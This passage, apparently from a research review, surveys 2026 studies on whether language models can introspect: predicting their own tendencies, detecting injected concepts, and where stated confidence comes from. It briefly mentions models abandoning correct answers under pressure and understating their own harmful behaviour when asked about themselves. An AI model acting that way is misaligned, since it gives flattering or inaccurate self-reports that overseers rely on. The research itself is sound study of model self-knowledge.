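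Newer models, without special training, show little knowledge of their own tendencies. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how often models showed behaviours such as giving up a correct answer under pressure, and asked them to predict how these rates would vary between situations. When the models were given only a description of the situation, their predictions had a correlation of 0.04 with their behaviour. This rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. But the correlation was 0.28 when they saw the same questions and predicted the behaviour of "capable AI agents in general", and other models' average answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better still, at 0.35. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were no better at describing themselves than smaller models. The word "you" made models report less harmful behaviour than they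 predicted for AI agents in general.

A model can learn to describe itself accurately without being trained to do so. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained Qwen3-32B to choose products for fictional characters, each with hidden preferences, such as how much Gregor Samsa cares about a washing machine's noise. They never trained it to state these preferences. Early in training, its choices already had a correlation of 0.82 with the hidden preferences, but the preferences it stated had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. The second correlation later rose to 0.83.

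Atkinson and colleagues then compared the parts of the network that contributed to choosing with those that contributed to reporting. The similarity between the two sets was higher in models that reported accurately (0.34 against 0.08), which suggests that accurate reports came from the same stored information as the choices. The preferences belonged to characters, so the result concerns how the model plays them. Researchers could still look for the same overlap between stating a confidence and acting on it.

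### What the input alone reveals

Some experiments directly test whether models can report their activations. Li Ji-An and colleagues showed models sentences labelled according to the models' own activations, and the models learned to label new sentences. In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel found that simple classifiers could label the sentences at least as well from the input alone, before the network had processed it. When the researchers based the labels on an arbitrary direction in the activations, unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the models did little better than they would have by always giving the most common label.

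Singh and colleagues found the same weakness in a test of beliefs. Suppose a model has learned that the capital of France is Paris, but its context says Rome. They measured how strongly the network represented each answer and asked the model to classify that strength as one of three levels. Gemma 3 27B correctly classified the strength of the answer it had learned 48% of the time. A classifier given only the names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 57% of the time. Names that appear often in training texts may go with stronger beliefs, and an outsider can learn that pattern too.

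Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, removed such clues from a test of whether models can control their activations. The models had to repeat one fixed sentence while raising a score computed from their activations, without being told what the score measured. They could not reliably raise it.

### Injected concepts

Lindsey's main experiment changes the model's internal state without changing the text. He recorded a Claude model's activations for a request such as "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activations for other words. He then added the difference to the model's activations while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought. He counted a trial as a success only if the model said it noticed something before mentioning the word, and then named the concept correctly.

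Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials with the best settings, and never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection. Injections did not make it say "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards "yes" does not explain the result. But when Lindsey did not explain the experiment and asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the concept. In one failure, where the injected concept was "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

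We can compare these results with the introspection axioms, although an injected concept is not a belief. The model always correctly said when the state was absent, as negative introspection would require, but it usually failed to report the state when it was present, contrary to positive introspection. A model that always said "no" would also be right on every trial where the state was absent, so the perfect record on those trials is weak evidence of introspection.

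Singh and colleagues question what the successes show, because in Lindsey's trials "someone altered my activations" and "my state is unusual" are true at the same times. They added trials in which the only unusual thing was a prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, two open-weight models that reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often reported an injection in these trials too. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, the models still could not tell the two cases apart. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may detect only that something is odd. They could not test the Claude models, which named the injected concept in successful trials. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that models can detect a change without identifying its content.

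In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) designed a harder task. They injected a concept at one of ten marked positions in a fixed text, or at none, and the model had to name the position or answer "none". Guessing among the positions would be right 10% of the time.

| Model | Right position, after an injection | "None", without an injection |
|---|---|---|
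| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |

They then traced the answers to two small groups of attention heads. "Gate heads" in the middle layers influenced whether the model reported a change, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer influenced which position it named. When the researchers redirected the router heads' attention to a different position, that position became the most common answer. When they reset the gate heads to the state they have without an injection, the model reported fewer changes, even if the router heads still carried the position.

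These results are good evidence of grounding and internality, since the text was identical and only the first token of the answer counted. They are weaker evidence of a metacognitive representation, because a simple rule that picks the most unusual of ten positions could give the same answers. The figures also come from concepts that Zou and colleagues selected because the models located them well. The results depend on the labels too. When the labels were digits in random order, Llama answered "none" in only 13% of the trials without an injection.

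In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) found no such ability with a broader range of interventions. Ferrara asked eight open-weight models whether anything in their computation had changed, and their answers were no better than chance (AUROC 0.5007). A probe could detect the changes in the two models where Ferrara tested this, with accuracies of 75% and 96%, so the information was present in those models. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the same answer every time but stated less confidence after an intervention. Its stated confidence distinguished trials with an intervention from those without one, with an AUROC of 0.647.

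### What a number on a scale measures

Ferrara's result suggests that a number can carry information that a model's words leave out, but that information may be about the model's state after the question rather than before it. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) asked eight models with 1 to 27 billion weights to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were. They compared each rating with readings from a probe for the same state, taken before and after the question. Where the ratings and readings were positively related, the probe explained 2.0% of the variation in ratings when read before the question and 13.6% when read afterwards.

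The question itself changed the probe's reading, typically by about three standard deviations compared with an ordinary next message. A question about the length of the last response changed it just as much. Steering along the probe's direction usually moved the rating as expected, so the models used this information. But the rating was more closely related to the probe for the state being rated than to the probes for the other three states in only 9 of 32 cases.

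The study did not test confidence, and a probe trained on whole responses may behave differently at the single token where an answer begins. But the same problem could affect confidence. If asking "How sure are you?" changes a model's internal uncertainty, an accurate answer would describe the model's uncertainty after the question, not the uncertainty that guided its earlier decision.

### Three possible sources of a confidence figure

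A model's stated confidence of "90%" might come from a habit of wording. Cacioli reports that models with 3 to 9 billion weights, when simply asked for a percentage, state nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not their answers are right. People often sound sure of the answers they write down, and a model can learn to sound sure without assessing anything.

A model's stated confidence might instead come from judging how hard the question is, as an outsider would. A model can learn that people and models often get obscure dates wrong, and state less confidence when asked for one. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers were right. Given the questions and answers, Qwen predicted whether Llama's answers were right more accurately than Llama did. Given only the questions, the two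 predicted either model's results about equally well.

The model might instead read an internal state that formed as it answered. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found the best evidence for this in Gemma 3 27B. The model answered trivia questions and then rated its confidence. Information about the rating appeared in the activations at the line break right after the answer, before the model had read any request for a rating. When the researchers copied these activations from an answer with a low rating into one with a high rating, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Copying in the other direction raised it.

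Another experiment blocked the flow of information to the point where the model states its confidence. Blocking information from the question and answer had no more effect than a control, which changed about 10% of ratings. With a short prompt, blocking information from the line break changed up to 21%. The model therefore seems to retrieve a stored assessment, at least in part, instead of making a new one when asked. This assessment is more than a token probability. The probabilities of the answer's tokens explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%.

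This satisfies Lindsey's criteria of grounding and internality, but the stored assessment could still contain only what another reader could work out from the question and answer. The researchers pasted the model's earlier answer into the prompt, which produces the same activations as writing it, so the same process would presumably assess an answer that another model had written.

### A comparison that would tell them apart

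Habit is the easiest source to detect. If researchers ask for confidence in several formats, a figure that comes from habit will hardly vary between questions, or will vary mainly with the format. Ghosh and colleagues found weak agreement between formats in small models, which fits this explanation.

To separate an internal state from a judgement of difficulty, researchers can use questions that exactly one of two models, A and B, answers correctly. If a ranking of these questions by difficulty predicts A's correct answers with an AUROC of 0.6, it predicts B's with an AUROC of 0.4, because B is wrong whenever A is right. The two values always add up to 1, so no shared judgement of difficulty can beat chance for both models.

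An outsider might still know that A is better at sport and B at music. Researchers should therefore also train B on A's past results, show it the same questions and answers, and have it predict when A is right. They should do the same with the roles reversed.

| Source of the figure | Several formats | Questions that only one model gets right |
|---|---|---|
| Habit of wording | Ratings barely vary, or change with the format | Ratings do not separate right answers from wrong ones |
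| Judgement of difficulty | Questions keep roughly the same order | The other model predicts a model's errors as well as its own ratings do |
| Internal state | Questions keep roughly the same order | Each model's ratings predict its own errors better than the other model can |

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison, using probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly from either its own activations on reading the question or another model's. Over all questions, the model's own activations had no consistent advantage. But the three models, with 7 to 9 billion weights, were right or wrong together on 75% to 80% of questions, which could hide an advantage on the rest. On the factual questions where the models differed, a model's own activations did better by about 5%, but they had no advantage in mathematics. A model's success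 in recalling a fact may depend on what its own weights have stored, while the difficulty of a calculation is easier to predict from another model's activations.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar result for answers in progress. Before a model had stated its answer, a probe of its activations predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for simple features of the text. But across questions, a language model trained to read the same text predicted correctness about as well. The activations still carried a signal about which of two answers to the same question was right, which the question's difficulty could not provide.

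These studies show what information a model's activations contain, but not whether its stated confidence uses that information. Binder and colleagues cite one comparison, by Kadavath and colleagues in 2022, between models' predictions of whether they will answer correctly and a second model's predictions about them. The results were mixed but generally positive in models of GPT-3's generation. Repeating the comparison with current models would show whether a stated 90% contains information that another model could not supply. If it did, researchers would still have to find out which internal state the 90% came from. Kumaran's results suggest that it could be readiness to commit to the answer instead of a credence.
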